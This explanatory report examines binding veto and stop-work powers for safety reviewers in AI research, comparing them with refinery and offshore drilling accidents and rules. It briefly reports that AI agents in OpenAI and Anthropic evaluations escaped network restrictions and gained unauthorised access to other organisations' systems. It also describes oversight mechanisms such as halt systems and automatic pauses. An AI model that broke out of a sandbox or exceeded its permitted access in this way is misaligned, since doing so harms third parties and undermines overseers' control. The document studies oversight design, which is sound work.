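# Binding veto power for safety reviewers inside AI research teams

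## What a binding veto is and what it could stop in AI research

A reviewer with a binding veto can stop work from starting or continuing, and the people running the work cannot overrule the decision. Similar powers exist in several fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Oil companies commonly tell their workers that anyone may halt a job they believe is unsafe, some car makers let assembly workers stop the line, and American researchers generally need an ethics board's approval before they begin a study on human subjects. Whether safety reviewers in AI research should have a similar power became a practical question in 2026, after AI systems being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

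One way to arrange a binding veto is to give it to a paired review team, a group of safety reviewers whom the company assigns to one research team. They follow that team's work closely, because reviewers who meet a project only once a quarter learn mostly what its leaders choose to present. They report to someone other than the research manager, who therefore has no say over their pay or promotion.

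### What reviewers could stop

A reviewer could step in at several points in a developer's work on a model. The earliest is the training run, the long computation in which the model learns. A run can pose risks before any customer uses the model, because companies now train models as agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other software. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success, the model is already acting on real computers, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

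Evaluations, the tests a developer runs to find out what a model can do, carry a similar risk when they test a dangerous ability. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. A reviewer who could veto only public releases would have had no power to stop any of this work.

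A veto could also apply to use inside the company, where staff may set a model to write code or run experiments long before the public sees it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Public release is the last stage and the most familiar place for a review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists different precautions for each stage: sandboxes for research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for release.

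A company can stop a release just by not publishing the model, but work already running on thousands of machines is harder to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output, and that halts this output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. So OpenAI, at least, has the technical means to stop this work very quickly, but who may order a stop is a separate question.

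### Proposals for AI companies

Looser versions of the idea exist, but nobody appears to have proposed giving each AI research team a standing review team with a veto that no research manager can override.

The closest proposal to a binding veto inside a research team is Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan for an independent team inside each leading laboratory, with an employee's access, its own funding and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions. The list covers starting a training run above a stated amount of computation, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. A concern would go to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The team would watch a whole laboratory rather than one research group, and it would get the power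 to halt actions only at a later stage of the plan. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that companies publish who holds such powers. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

OpenAI's scheme gives the veto to executives. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A different member of staff looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, among them the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief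 scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. This is a true veto, but the reviewers who know the work from day to day do not hold it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the company had already begun to put the guidelines into effect.

An even looser arrangement gives outside assessors access from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. A month earlier, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything.

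### Advice, gates and stop orders

Much of what companies call safety review is advisory, so the decision-maker is free to reject its conclusions. A board of directors can also lack the power to block a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' safety policies, quotes a clause from Anthropic's policy of the time. Under that clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to deploy a model and shared their decision with the board before going ahead. The board also had to approve changes to the policy itself, but the clause gave it no vote on individual deployments.

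A veto can be an approval gate, which prevents work from starting until reviewers say yes, or a stop order, which halts work already under way. The two differ in practice when reviewers do nothing. A reviewer who is busy, unsure or afraid of an argument holds up the work at a gate by not signing, but lets it continue if they have only a stop order.

Gates work well for events with a clear beginning, such as a release. They work less well for a training run, because the model's behaviour changes during the run and problems may appear weeks after sign-off. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by reversing the usual default. 卜 reports that if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. The pause therefore doesn't depend on someone having the courage to order it. However, this works only for problems the monitoring system can recognise,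 and someone must still decide what happens after the pause.

### What makes a veto bind

Two companies may give their reviewers the same veto on paper but very different powers in practice, depending largely on who may override it. An override is a decision by someone higher up that sets a veto or stop order aside. The chief executive or the board may still be able to override a veto that binds every research manager. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's earlier rules for catastrophic risk, supports the board's explicit power to overrule management but notes that whoever can overrule a decision is in theory the one making it. It also raises the concern that the structure contained no veto points. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow overrides but have the laboratory publish in advance who may override a stop, and then publish each override with the person's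 name and reasons.

Restart authority is the power to decide that stopped work may resume. If the research manager holds it, the manager can end a stop order at any time. A company could instead keep work stopped until the research team persuades someone outside the team, such as the board, that resuming is safe. The emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch puts the burden on those who want the work to stay stopped. The stop is short, only the independent body can extend it, and work resumes if that body doesn't act in time.

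A veto's scope matters as much as its strength. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Even an absolute veto with that scope could not stop most internal use. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to exploit this by defining the actions that trigger a stop so narrowly that the veto never applies.

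What a veto can stop also depends on what reviewers can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even full access does not guarantee that reviewers will recognise a problem. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's own engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

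Finally, reviewers' independence depends partly on who sets their pay and who can remove them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating laboratories to pay into a common fund, and they don't want the laboratory to be able to dismiss the person who can order a stop. OpenAI's veto holders are its own senior employees. IT之家 reports that the research leaders responsible for a run are also held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. This gives them a reason to care about safety, but they still have their reasons to want the run to go ahead.

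### The arguments for and against

The main argument for a veto is that people who gain from speed should not judge the risk alone. A research leader whose standing depends on the next model will tend to read doubtful evidence in its favour, even in good faith. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped their test environments. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A veto would have let the employees block the tests, which an e-mail could not do. It is less clear whether they would have used it against the same executives and under the same deadline.

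However, a reviewer may lose nothing by delaying a project, and so has every reason to ask for one more test, while the team loses computing time, revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. Competition strengthens this objection, because a company that stops alone may fall behind without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and would bring stops on training and release into force only once a set number of laboratories had signed up. The drawback is that the veto would have no effect until then.

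Defenders can reply that a veto has most of its effect without being used, because teams fix problems to avoid a refusal. They can cite bank supervision as a model. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, supervisors write letters and issue warnings far more often than they withdraw a licence. But the same account also warns of the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

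Another objection is that a company has more reason to fill a post with someone agreeable if the post carries a veto. The fair comparison may then be between a perceptive adviser who has to persuade and a compliant reviewer who could refuse but seldom sees a problem.

### When stopping is worth it

A small calculation shows how far the interests of an organisation and its reviewer can part. The numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing about any real project. Suppose that stopping the work costs the organisation an amount D, whether or not the hazard turns out to be real, and that with probability p the hazard is real and stopping averts a harm H. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm averted, p × H, exceeds D, which is to say when

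p > D/H.

With D = 1 and H = 100, the organisation should stop whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. About 99 in 100 stops made at that threshold would turn out to have been unnecessary, but they would still have been the right decisions.

Now take a reviewer who loses c after a false alarm and m after a missed hazard. Stopping costs this reviewer (1 − p) × c on average, and staying silent costs p × m. The reviewer therefore stops only when

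p > c/(c + m).

If a false alarm and a missed hazard hurt the reviewer equally (c = m), the reviewer's threshold for stopping work is a 50% chance of harm. At a 10% chance, the reviewer would let the work continue, even though stopping it would gain the organisation, on average, ten times what it spends. The two thresholds match only if a false alarm hurts the reviewer 1/99 as much as a missed hazard.

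If c is zero, the reviewer stops work at any chance of harm above zero, as opponents of a veto fear. A manager who bears all of D but feels only a tenth of H will wait until the risk reaches 10%. The formula also gives a reason to treat brief and long halts differently. If D is 0.1 for a brief pause instead of 1, and the pause still averts the harm, the organisation should accept it at a risk of one in a thousand.

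A formal veto makes a reviewer's decision to stop work binding, but the reviewer still risks the same personal losses and may not use it. Loss of access or status raises c, as when colleagues respond to a stoppage by sharing less, holding meetings without the reviewer or blocking a promotion. Capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review, can lower m or lead a reviewer to accept the research team's own low estimate of p. The close daily contact that a paired team requires may speed it up. Veto avoidance means arranging, labelling or timing work so that it never comes before the reviewers who could stop it. Even a reviewer with perfectly balanced incentives cannot prevent this. For example, if the rule covers training runs above a stated amount of computation, a team can plan its run to finish just below that amount.

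## The 2012 Chevron Richmond fire and why workers do not stop unsafe work

Stop-work authority is the oil and gas industry's name for the policy that lets any worker halt an unsafe job. US safety law does not include such a right, according to the United Steelworkers guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022). Unions therefore bargain for it, although many companies have such a policy anyway.

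Chevron's stop-work policy covers both drilling and refining. It makes stopping unsafe work a responsibility as well as a right, and it sets out four steps: stop, notify, correct and resume. On paper, any worker can take the first step at any time without permission. On 6 August 2012, about 40 people came to look at or deal with a leaking pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Some of them thought the unit should be shut down, but nobody formally used the policy to stop it.

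### The leak and the fire

The pipe belonged to a unit that heats crude oil to separate it into its components. It carried light gas oil at about 640°F (338°C), roughly the temperature at which it catches fire by itself in air. An operator on a routine round found the leak at about 3.50 pm, according to *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the final report of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Oil was dripping from the insulated pipe, 14 feet overhead, at about 40 drips a minute. The operator could see that the pipe could not be isolated from the rest of the unit.

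A supervisor and the shift team leader judged the leak serious but too small to require a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department. Two inspectors then told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but recent measurements showed enough metal to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as a support rubbing against the pipe, and considered fitting a clamp over the leak while the unit ran. They wanted to see the leak before choosing between a clamp and a shutdown, which required removing the insulation.

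Firefighters first pulled at the insulation from the ground with a hooked pole. The whole pipe moved, and the group decided this method was too dangerous. Contractors built a scaffold instead, and two firefighters climbed it and began to strip off the metal sheathing around the insulation. White vapour came out, but they carried on. Then oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Their colleagues put out the flames, the two came down, and the hose teams then knocked off insulation with jets of water. Managers did not decide to shut the unit down, which takes hours, until oil was spraying from the pipe.

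The pipe ruptured and released a cloud of hot vapour that engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later, at 6.33 pm. Eighteen had escaped by then, and the last, a firefighter inside a fire engine, got out through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees suffered minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted around 20 of them.

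More than two hours had passed since the operator found the leak. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that this was long enough for an emergency shutdown, or at least to get the liquid out of the line. The attempts to see the leak had also made it worse, and tests on the metal suggest that the firefighters' pole may have pierced the thinned pipe.

### Why nobody gave the order

Some participants told investigators they had been uneasy about the work, and some had recommended a shutdown. One employee had said the unit should shut down if nobody could isolate the pipe, and then "walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions." Another had asked whether they should stop and rethink the job. A manager replied that this was an emergency and the work had to happen right away. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee gave up: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping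 the job myself."

The first employee acted as though only the most senior person present could stop the work, although everyone had that power. Once the managers arrived, the employee could in effect only advise. The second employee expected to take the blame alone for a false alarm, and also faced what the Chemical Safety Board calls group think, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and go along with the group. In the threshold example of the previous section, this is someone for whom a false alarm has worse consequences than a missed hazard, because dozens of others would share the blame for a fire.

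The Board also gives a reason that has little to do with courage. Stop-work authority becomes an option only after other protections have failed, so workers have to decide during the emergency whether to use it, under stress and with a job half done.

Lack of information also played a part. Some firefighters believed the oil was about 130°F (54°C), and investigators thought some of them would probably have objected if they had known the real temperature. Nobody deciding what to do knew that the leaking section contained very little silicon and had therefore corroded much faster than the fittings that inspectors had measured. People would still have lacked these facts even if they had been more willing to speak up.

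Workers at Richmond had successfully used Chevron's policy when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or took too few precautions at height. The Board found that they had difficulty using it for leaks, vibrations and other process problems, especially when the remedy might be to shut down a unit. Stopping a job on a ladder delays work by a few minutes, and anyone can see what is wrong, whereas shutting down a crude unit interrupts a large part of the refinery's business. At Richmond, the evidence for a shutdown was a slow drip that inspectors had apparently explained.

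The refinery's own surveys had shown a problem before the fire. In 2008, 95% of the 389 operators and mechanics who responded wanted to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they would. By 2010, the share who thought stopping unsafe work could get someone into trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%.

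The Board calls both changes statistically significant, but the fall among managers and engineers is weaker evidence than that suggests, because only 47 of them answered in 2008. A standard comparison gives about an 11% probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The rise among operators and mechanics is more convincing, but most of them still did not say they feared trouble.

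Workers may have learned more from experience than from the policy. In April 2010, a pipe carrying hot jet fuel leaked at the same refinery. Operators expressed serious concern about running the unit, but it ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse.

A paired review team would avoid some of these problems because its members would not work for the research manager. But they could still be alone in a group that had agreed to continue, or lack the one fact that would have changed their minds.

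### The earlier fire at Tosco Avon

The Board had reached a similar view of stop-work authority more than a decade before. In February 1999, a corroded pipe carrying naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, sprang a pinhole leak at Tosco's Avon refinery, in the same county as Richmond. Workers spent 13 days trying to isolate and drain the pipe, but the leak kept coming back. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Tosco Avon Refinery Fire*, the unit operator argued for shutting down the process before anyone replaced the pipe, but a maintenance supervisor decided to replace it with the unit running. When workers cut the pipe open, naphtha burst out onto hot equipment and caught fire, killing four men and critically injuring a fifth.

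Tosco's managers said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. One disadvantage of giving everyone the power to stop work is that managers can then blame workers for doing a dangerous job they were assigned.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Fire Incident* (2001) rejected the argument and called reliance on individual workers "an ineffective substitute for management oversight of hazardous work activities." The Board pointed out that the pressure to finish is greatest once a job has begun, when stopping leaves contractors and equipment idle at the company's expense. A worker who wants to stop may also have to go against a supervisor's direct instruction.

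Tosco required a permit for the job, but this was a weak check. On the day of the fire, a unit operator alone authorised the permit, and no operations supervisor reviewed it or inspected the site. Tosco had classed the job as low-risk maintenance and did not reclassify it when workers could not drain the pipe. Its rules required workers to drain a pipe before opening it, but did not specify what to do if they couldn't.

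The Board recommended a written hazard evaluation by people from several disciplines before any dangerous job, approval at a higher level for more hazardous work, and a written protocol for shutdown decisions. Chevron's Richmond refinery still had no such protocol for leaks in 2012.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Safety engineers rank protections by effectiveness in a hierarchy of controls. At Richmond, a pipe made of steel with more chromium would have ranked high, because it corrodes far more slowly and depends less on anyone's vigilance. Inspections and written procedures rank much lower. The Chemical Safety Board ranks stop-work authority lower still, because it is not a formal procedure and works only if someone asserts themselves at a difficult moment.

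The Board would rather have refineries decide in advance which leaks require a shutdown. People at the scene then only have to determine whether a leak meets the criteria. That is easier than judging whether the danger justifies a shutdown, and they can cite the rule instead of defending a personal opinion.

Chevron wrote a leak protocol of this kind after the fire. When someone finds a leak, the emergency team goes to the site, everyone without a task there leaves, and operators, managers, inspectors and engineers meet at a safe distance. They go through a checklist that covers the likely cause, the pressure and temperature, the pipe's corrosion history, whether the fluid is toxic, and whether it is hot enough to ignite by itself. The protocol gives examples of leaks that require a shutdown, and the Board concluded that a leak like the one in 2012 would now be among them.

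The Board also asked the American Petroleum Institute, which writes standards for the industry, to recommend a similar rule to other refineries. Staff would isolate a leaking pipe or, if they could not, shut down the unit when the fluid posed an immediate danger, for instance because it was toxic or close to its ignition temperature. In 2012 the first operator to see the leak knew that nobody could isolate the pipe, and the oil inside was at about its ignition temperature. Under this rule, once somebody had checked the temperature, the group would have had grounds for a shutdown within minutes, without having to agree on the cause of the leak.

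OpenAI's automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts applies the same idea to training runs, and it goes further than Chevron's protocol because no person has to order the pause.

The evidence for the protocol is a reconstruction of one afternoon. The earlier history of the same pipe shows how preset criteria can fail. Chevron used written criteria to decide which repairs to make during planned shutdowns. Requests to replace this stretch of pipe did not meet them in 2007 or 2011, because the measurements came from fittings that corroded more slowly. In 2009 Chevron's metallurgists had recommended that refineries inspect every component of pipes like this one, but the planners did not consider that recommendation a sufficient reason for the work. The staff who had asked for the replacement could have appealed informally to the unit's manager, but none of them did.

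Chevron staff also lowered the pipe thickness that triggers an engineering review from 0.14 to 0.1 inches, after measurements in 2011 indicated that the pipe would become thinner than 0.14 inches before the next planned shutdown in 2016. They based the change on a calculation for one small part of the line, and it allowed the pipe to stay in service. Chevron did not require a formal review by several people before such a change. The Board recommended a technical review before anyone lowers a trigger in future. A veto that depends on preset limits for an AI model would have the same problem if the research team could revise the limits, because the team would have little need to overrule the reviewers.

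### How often workers step in

The people at Richmond were in an emergency, with managers watching, so their silence may not be typical. In 2010 the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm, asked employees in 14 countries what they do when they see a colleague working unsafely. More than 2,600 people answered the online survey, from labourers on drilling rigs to chief operating officers, and two-thirds of them worked in oil and gas services. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, report that respondents saw an average of about three unsafe acts a week and stepped in on 39% of them.

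Lack of formal permission cannot explain the low figure. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), a second article by the same researchers, reports that 97% of respondents worked for a company whose policy allowed them to stop unsafe work.

About a quarter of respondents said their usual reason for keeping quiet was that the other person would become defensive or angry, and about a fifth said it was that speaking up would make no difference. They did not mainly blame their supervisors. They reported that people reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%, and that about one intervention in five failed to stop the unsafe act even temporarily.

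Part of the trouble may be how people approach each other. Ragain and colleagues found that 82% of respondents thought others usually act unsafely to avoid extra effort, but only 8% gave that as their own usual reason. More than half said that when they acted unsafely, they usually had not realised it. A worker who assumes that a colleague is lazy will probably start the conversation badly.

These numbers need some caution because they come from people's memories of their own behaviour, and each respondent decided what counted as unsafe. The two leading reasons for silence together account for fewer than half of the respondents. The researchers' firm provides training, so it has an interest in their conclusion that workers need better skills for these conversations. Respondents stepped in more often, 62% of the time, on acts they also recorded under their company's observation scheme, but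 this doesn't show that recording helps, because people may prefer to record the cases they have dealt with.

The survey mainly concerns workers speaking to other workers. The Chemical Safety Board cites it to support its account of Richmond, but telling a colleague to put on goggles is very different from telling a group of managers to shut down a crude unit. In 2014 Ron Ragain, one of the researchers, listed pressures closer to those in the Board's account, including production pressure, deference to authority and the bystander effect, in which people who see a problem together each leave it to someone else (Drilling Contractor, 2014).

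For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise the obstacles raised in those focus groups. Workers feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk and doubted that others would find them credible. Job security also mattered, and support from managers and teammates made stopping easier.

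The focus groups also suggest that formal policies can help, because workers found it useful to be able to cite the policy, or a breach of procedure, as their reason for stopping. But focus groups only show what workers say about stopping, and some may be reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they once carried on with a job they thought was dangerous.

### Crews that stop all the time

Havinga and colleagues avoided that problem by watching people work. One of them spent three months inside a water utility, and the findings on stopping work come mainly from time spent with six repair crews, ten operators in all, who fix burst mains, leaks and blocked sewers. Some crews were a single operator with a truck, and others were two people with an excavator. The work is dangerous because it involves traffic, heavy machinery, pressurised water and sometimes asbestos, but a mistake is unlikely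 to send thousands of people to a doctor.

These crews often stopped work. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs the researcher observed, sometimes after only looking at the site. Crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days. They usually called the dispatch office, explained what the job needed and moved on to another one. Nobody asked them to justify the decision, and new operators learned when to hand over a job as part of their ordinary training.

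Their reasons were mostly practical. A job might need a bigger crew or different tools, run beyond the end of the shift, or cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators did not think of these as safety decisions, although many made the work safer, for example by bringing in better equipment or sparing a tired operator a long job.

Written procedures had much less effect. Crews had to complete a checklist before each hazardous activity and were supposed to cancel the work if they could not meet its requirements. All but one crew said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day included a requirement they could not meet. They ticked the item, crossed it or left it blank, and did the job anyway, because the next crew would have had the same tools and problem. The researcher saw only one crew stop because of a checklist requirement. Their job was beside a railway line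 and needed a rail observer, whom the utility could arrange, and the operator recognised the need for one without opening the checklist.

Crews found it harder to stop work when the alternatives were poor. They disliked leaving an open hole, which could endanger the public, and felt more pressure to finish when customers had no water. If the job was urgent and no other crew was available, they agreed with the dispatch office to continue.

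Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should give workers another way to get the job done, and they doubt that assertiveness training or stop-work policies are the best way to support them. Ten operators at one utility are weak evidence for this. The researchers also counted as a stop any case in which a crew considered not finishing a job as originally assigned, or decided not to, so many of their stops are very different from halting a dangerous operation over a manager's objection. The study is also not fully independent of the focus groups, because Andrew Rae worked on both.

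### Where the studies part from the Board

The Chemical Safety Board describes stopping work as an act of dissent, which few people can manage under pressure. At the water utility, stopping was a routine scheduling choice. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the utility's crews could send the job elsewhere, while Richmond had no second crude unit to take over. When the utility's crews faced an urgent job with no replacement available, they tended to carry on too.

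If that is the right explanation, the disruption a stop causes matters at least as much as the courage of the person who orders it. A reviewer could pause an AI training run more easily if the researchers had other work ready and another project could use the machines. Pausing would be much harder if the run were the only thing the company still had to finish before a promised release.

The findings also conflict on written rules. The Board wants formal procedures to replace individual judgment, but Havinga and colleagues saw crews complete a procedure and ignore what it implied. The utility's checklists listed conditions that crews often could not meet, and left them with no better option than to go ahead. Tosco's rule about draining pipes had the same gap. Chevron's protocol, by contrast, specifies that staff should shut down the unit when a leak is too dangerous to repair. The Board's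 reconstruction does not show whether staff would follow the protocol when a shutdown would be expensive.

The studies also differ on whose reaction workers fear. Workers at Richmond feared the reaction of managers and the group around them, while those in the RAD Group's survey more often feared the reaction of the colleague doing the unsafe act. A safety reviewer who works closely with a research team could face both kinds of reaction.

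None of the three studies measures whether stop-work authority reduces accidents. The closest evidence that Havinga and colleagues cite is on aircraft crew training, which teaches junior members to challenge their superiors, among other skills. Some of these courses made people more willing to speak up during training exercises, but researchers have not found that such training as a whole improves safety.

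Counting stops would not settle the matter either. The water utility's count is high partly because vague reports from the public often sent the wrong crew to a job. A refinery with very few stops might be well run, or its workers might have learned to keep quiet.

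## Who may restart stopped work on rigs and in refineries

A worker's decision to stop a job isn't binding if a supervisor can restart it a minute later. American regulators and unions have tried several rules for who may restart the work. The offshore rules followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which the crew kept working even though they had full formal authority to stop.

### A pause and a restart on the Deepwater Horizon

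On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was sealing Macondo, a new well in the Gulf of Mexico, so that the rig could leave. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had done the cementing. *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the official inquiry by BOEMRE, the offshore regulator of the time, concluded that the cement barrier near the bottom of the well had failed.

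The crew had a chance to discover this with a negative test, which imitates the conditions after a rig has left to show whether the cement will hold back oil and gas. The first test showed a pressure difference between two pipes, which should have warned the crew that something was wrong with the cement or with the test. They discussed it, tested again on the second pipe and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that proved unfounded. At about 7.45 pm, after seeing no flow from the second pipe for 30 minutes, they declared the test a success. They did not notice that the well was flowing until 9.42 pm, when it was too late.

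This worked like a stop and a restart, though nobody called it that, and the people who had to finish the job also decided that it could continue. The National Academies found in a separate inquiry that the rig was sending data ashore, but that apparently nobody in authority at BP or a regulator was required to examine the test results before work continued.

Under company policy, anyone on board the Deepwater Horizon could have stopped the work. BP told its employees that they could halt a job at any time, and Transocean required its workers to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. BOEMRE found no evidence that anyone aboard that day had identified a risk that would justify shutting down. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that all three companies had stop-work programmes, but that the panel found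 nothing to suggest the crew knew of the multiple anomalies. Occupational Health & Safety's *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011) reports that the inquiry still listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause.

It was also unclear who was in charge of what. BP's communication plan made BP responsible for all decisions on the rig, while Transocean was responsible for safe operations and for protecting the people aboard. A "bridging document" joined the two companies' safety programmes, but Occupational Health & Safety reports that it did not cover well control, the prevention of blowouts. Inside BP, the separation of engineering from operations had left John Guide, who led the wells team, unsure what he could and couldn't do. Three days before the explosion, he complained to a colleague about last-minute changes and asked, "What is my authority?"

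In a confidential survey that Transocean commissioned in the weeks before the explosion, many of the rig's workers said they feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, according to SEJ's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, which quotes The New York Times. The World Socialist Web Site (2010), a partisan outlet quoting the same newspaper, reports that only about half of those interviewed felt they could report actions leading to a potentially risky situation without reprisal. The workers were afraid of executives on the mainland. A Lloyd's Register audit in March 2010 found strong mutual trust on board and a largely fair safety culture. Both findings may be right, because people can trust their crewmates and still fear head office. But if nobody on the rig wanted to stop the job that night, fear of reprisals may have had little to do with the outcome.

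### One named person offshore

In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement made stop-work authority compulsory in US federal waters. Under 30 CFR 250.1930, operators must give all personnel, including contractors, the "responsibility and authority" to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly way.

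A companion section, 30 CFR 250.1931, requires the operator to identify one person with ultimate work authority, the final say over safety and operations on a rig or platform. Everyone must know who that is at all times. If a rig is attached to a platform, one person must have this authority over both. Work may resume once that person determines that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable, which may be after the restart. The rule sets no minimum length for a stop and does not require the agreement of the worker who ordered it, so a decision that there was never any danger in effect overrides that worker.

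During the consultation, one commenter wanted a task's immediate supervisor to decide whether to restart it. The bureau refused because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety and operations of the whole facility (Federal Register, 2013). It also refused to let that person be elsewhere when a crew is working on a normally unmanned platform. A task supervisor would often be deciding whether to restart work that they oversee. The equivalent in an AI company would be to give the restart decision to the head of the laboratory instead of the research team's manager, though the head, who sees more of the company, also wants the model finished.

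As of August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows both sections unchanged since April 2013. A June 2026 revision did not change them. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, describes that revision as an update of the industry standards that the offshore rules incorporate.

The bureau can cite or fine an operator whose safety programme breaks the rules, or begin to disqualify it from operating. It does not appear to publish how often it has done so over stop-work authority. Operators must keep records of their stop-work training and reviews for two years, but the record-keeping section does not require them to count stops. Without a count, it is hard to tell whether the rule has changed what crews do.

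The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), in its own Macondo investigation, criticised the rule for setting its threshold at imminent danger. Offshore safety depends on several barriers, so the failure of one does not immediately put anyone in danger. The Board argued that losing a critical barrier should be enough to stop work even if the risk is not yet imminent. At Macondo, the time to stop was when the cement test gave a strange result, but nothing was visibly wrong on the rig at that moment. A veto limited to imminent harm would be similarly weak in AI research, because a flaw in a sandbox may be harmless until a model finds it.

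Some other countries divide authority between companies by law, which makes clear in advance who has final responsibility. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, if the well had been in British waters, Transocean would have had the main legal duty to keep operations on the rig safe, while BP would have remained responsible for designing the well safely. In Norwegian waters, BP would have been ultimately responsible for ensuring that everyone followed the rules.

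### California's rule for refineries

California adopted a safety rule for oil refineries in 2017, partly in response to the Chevron Richmond fire. The rule lets any employee, including a contractor's, recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the unit's qualified operator in charge because of a hazard in the process. That operator may then order the shutdown without permission from the refinery's management.

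Randy Sawyer, chief hazardous materials officer of the county that contains the Richmond refinery, described a closely related state programme in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018). Employees may also refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. They can report hazards anonymously, and the company must answer any written report in writing within 30 days. Sawyer acknowledged that shutting down a process is a "big thing" but said the programme gives employees more ability to act.

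The rule gives most employees only an advisory role in shutting down a unit, which is less authority than Chevron's policy formally gave them in 2012. The rule may still be more useful. California in effect agrees with the Richmond worker who left the decision to the head operator, and it ensures that the operator really has the power to make it. The operator also knows the unit and how to shut it down safely, which a passing contractor may not.

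The rule is less helpful on restarting work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked California to let workers and their representatives stop work they thought unsafe "until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes," which would have allowed an outside body to settle a dispute. Neither Sawyer nor the union that represents many refinery workers mentions such a provision in describing what California adopted. The Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* shows that it still accepted the state's response in 2021 as an adequate alternative. The Board noted that the rule did not do everything it had asked for, but it did not list stop-work authority among the missing parts.

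### Three union contracts

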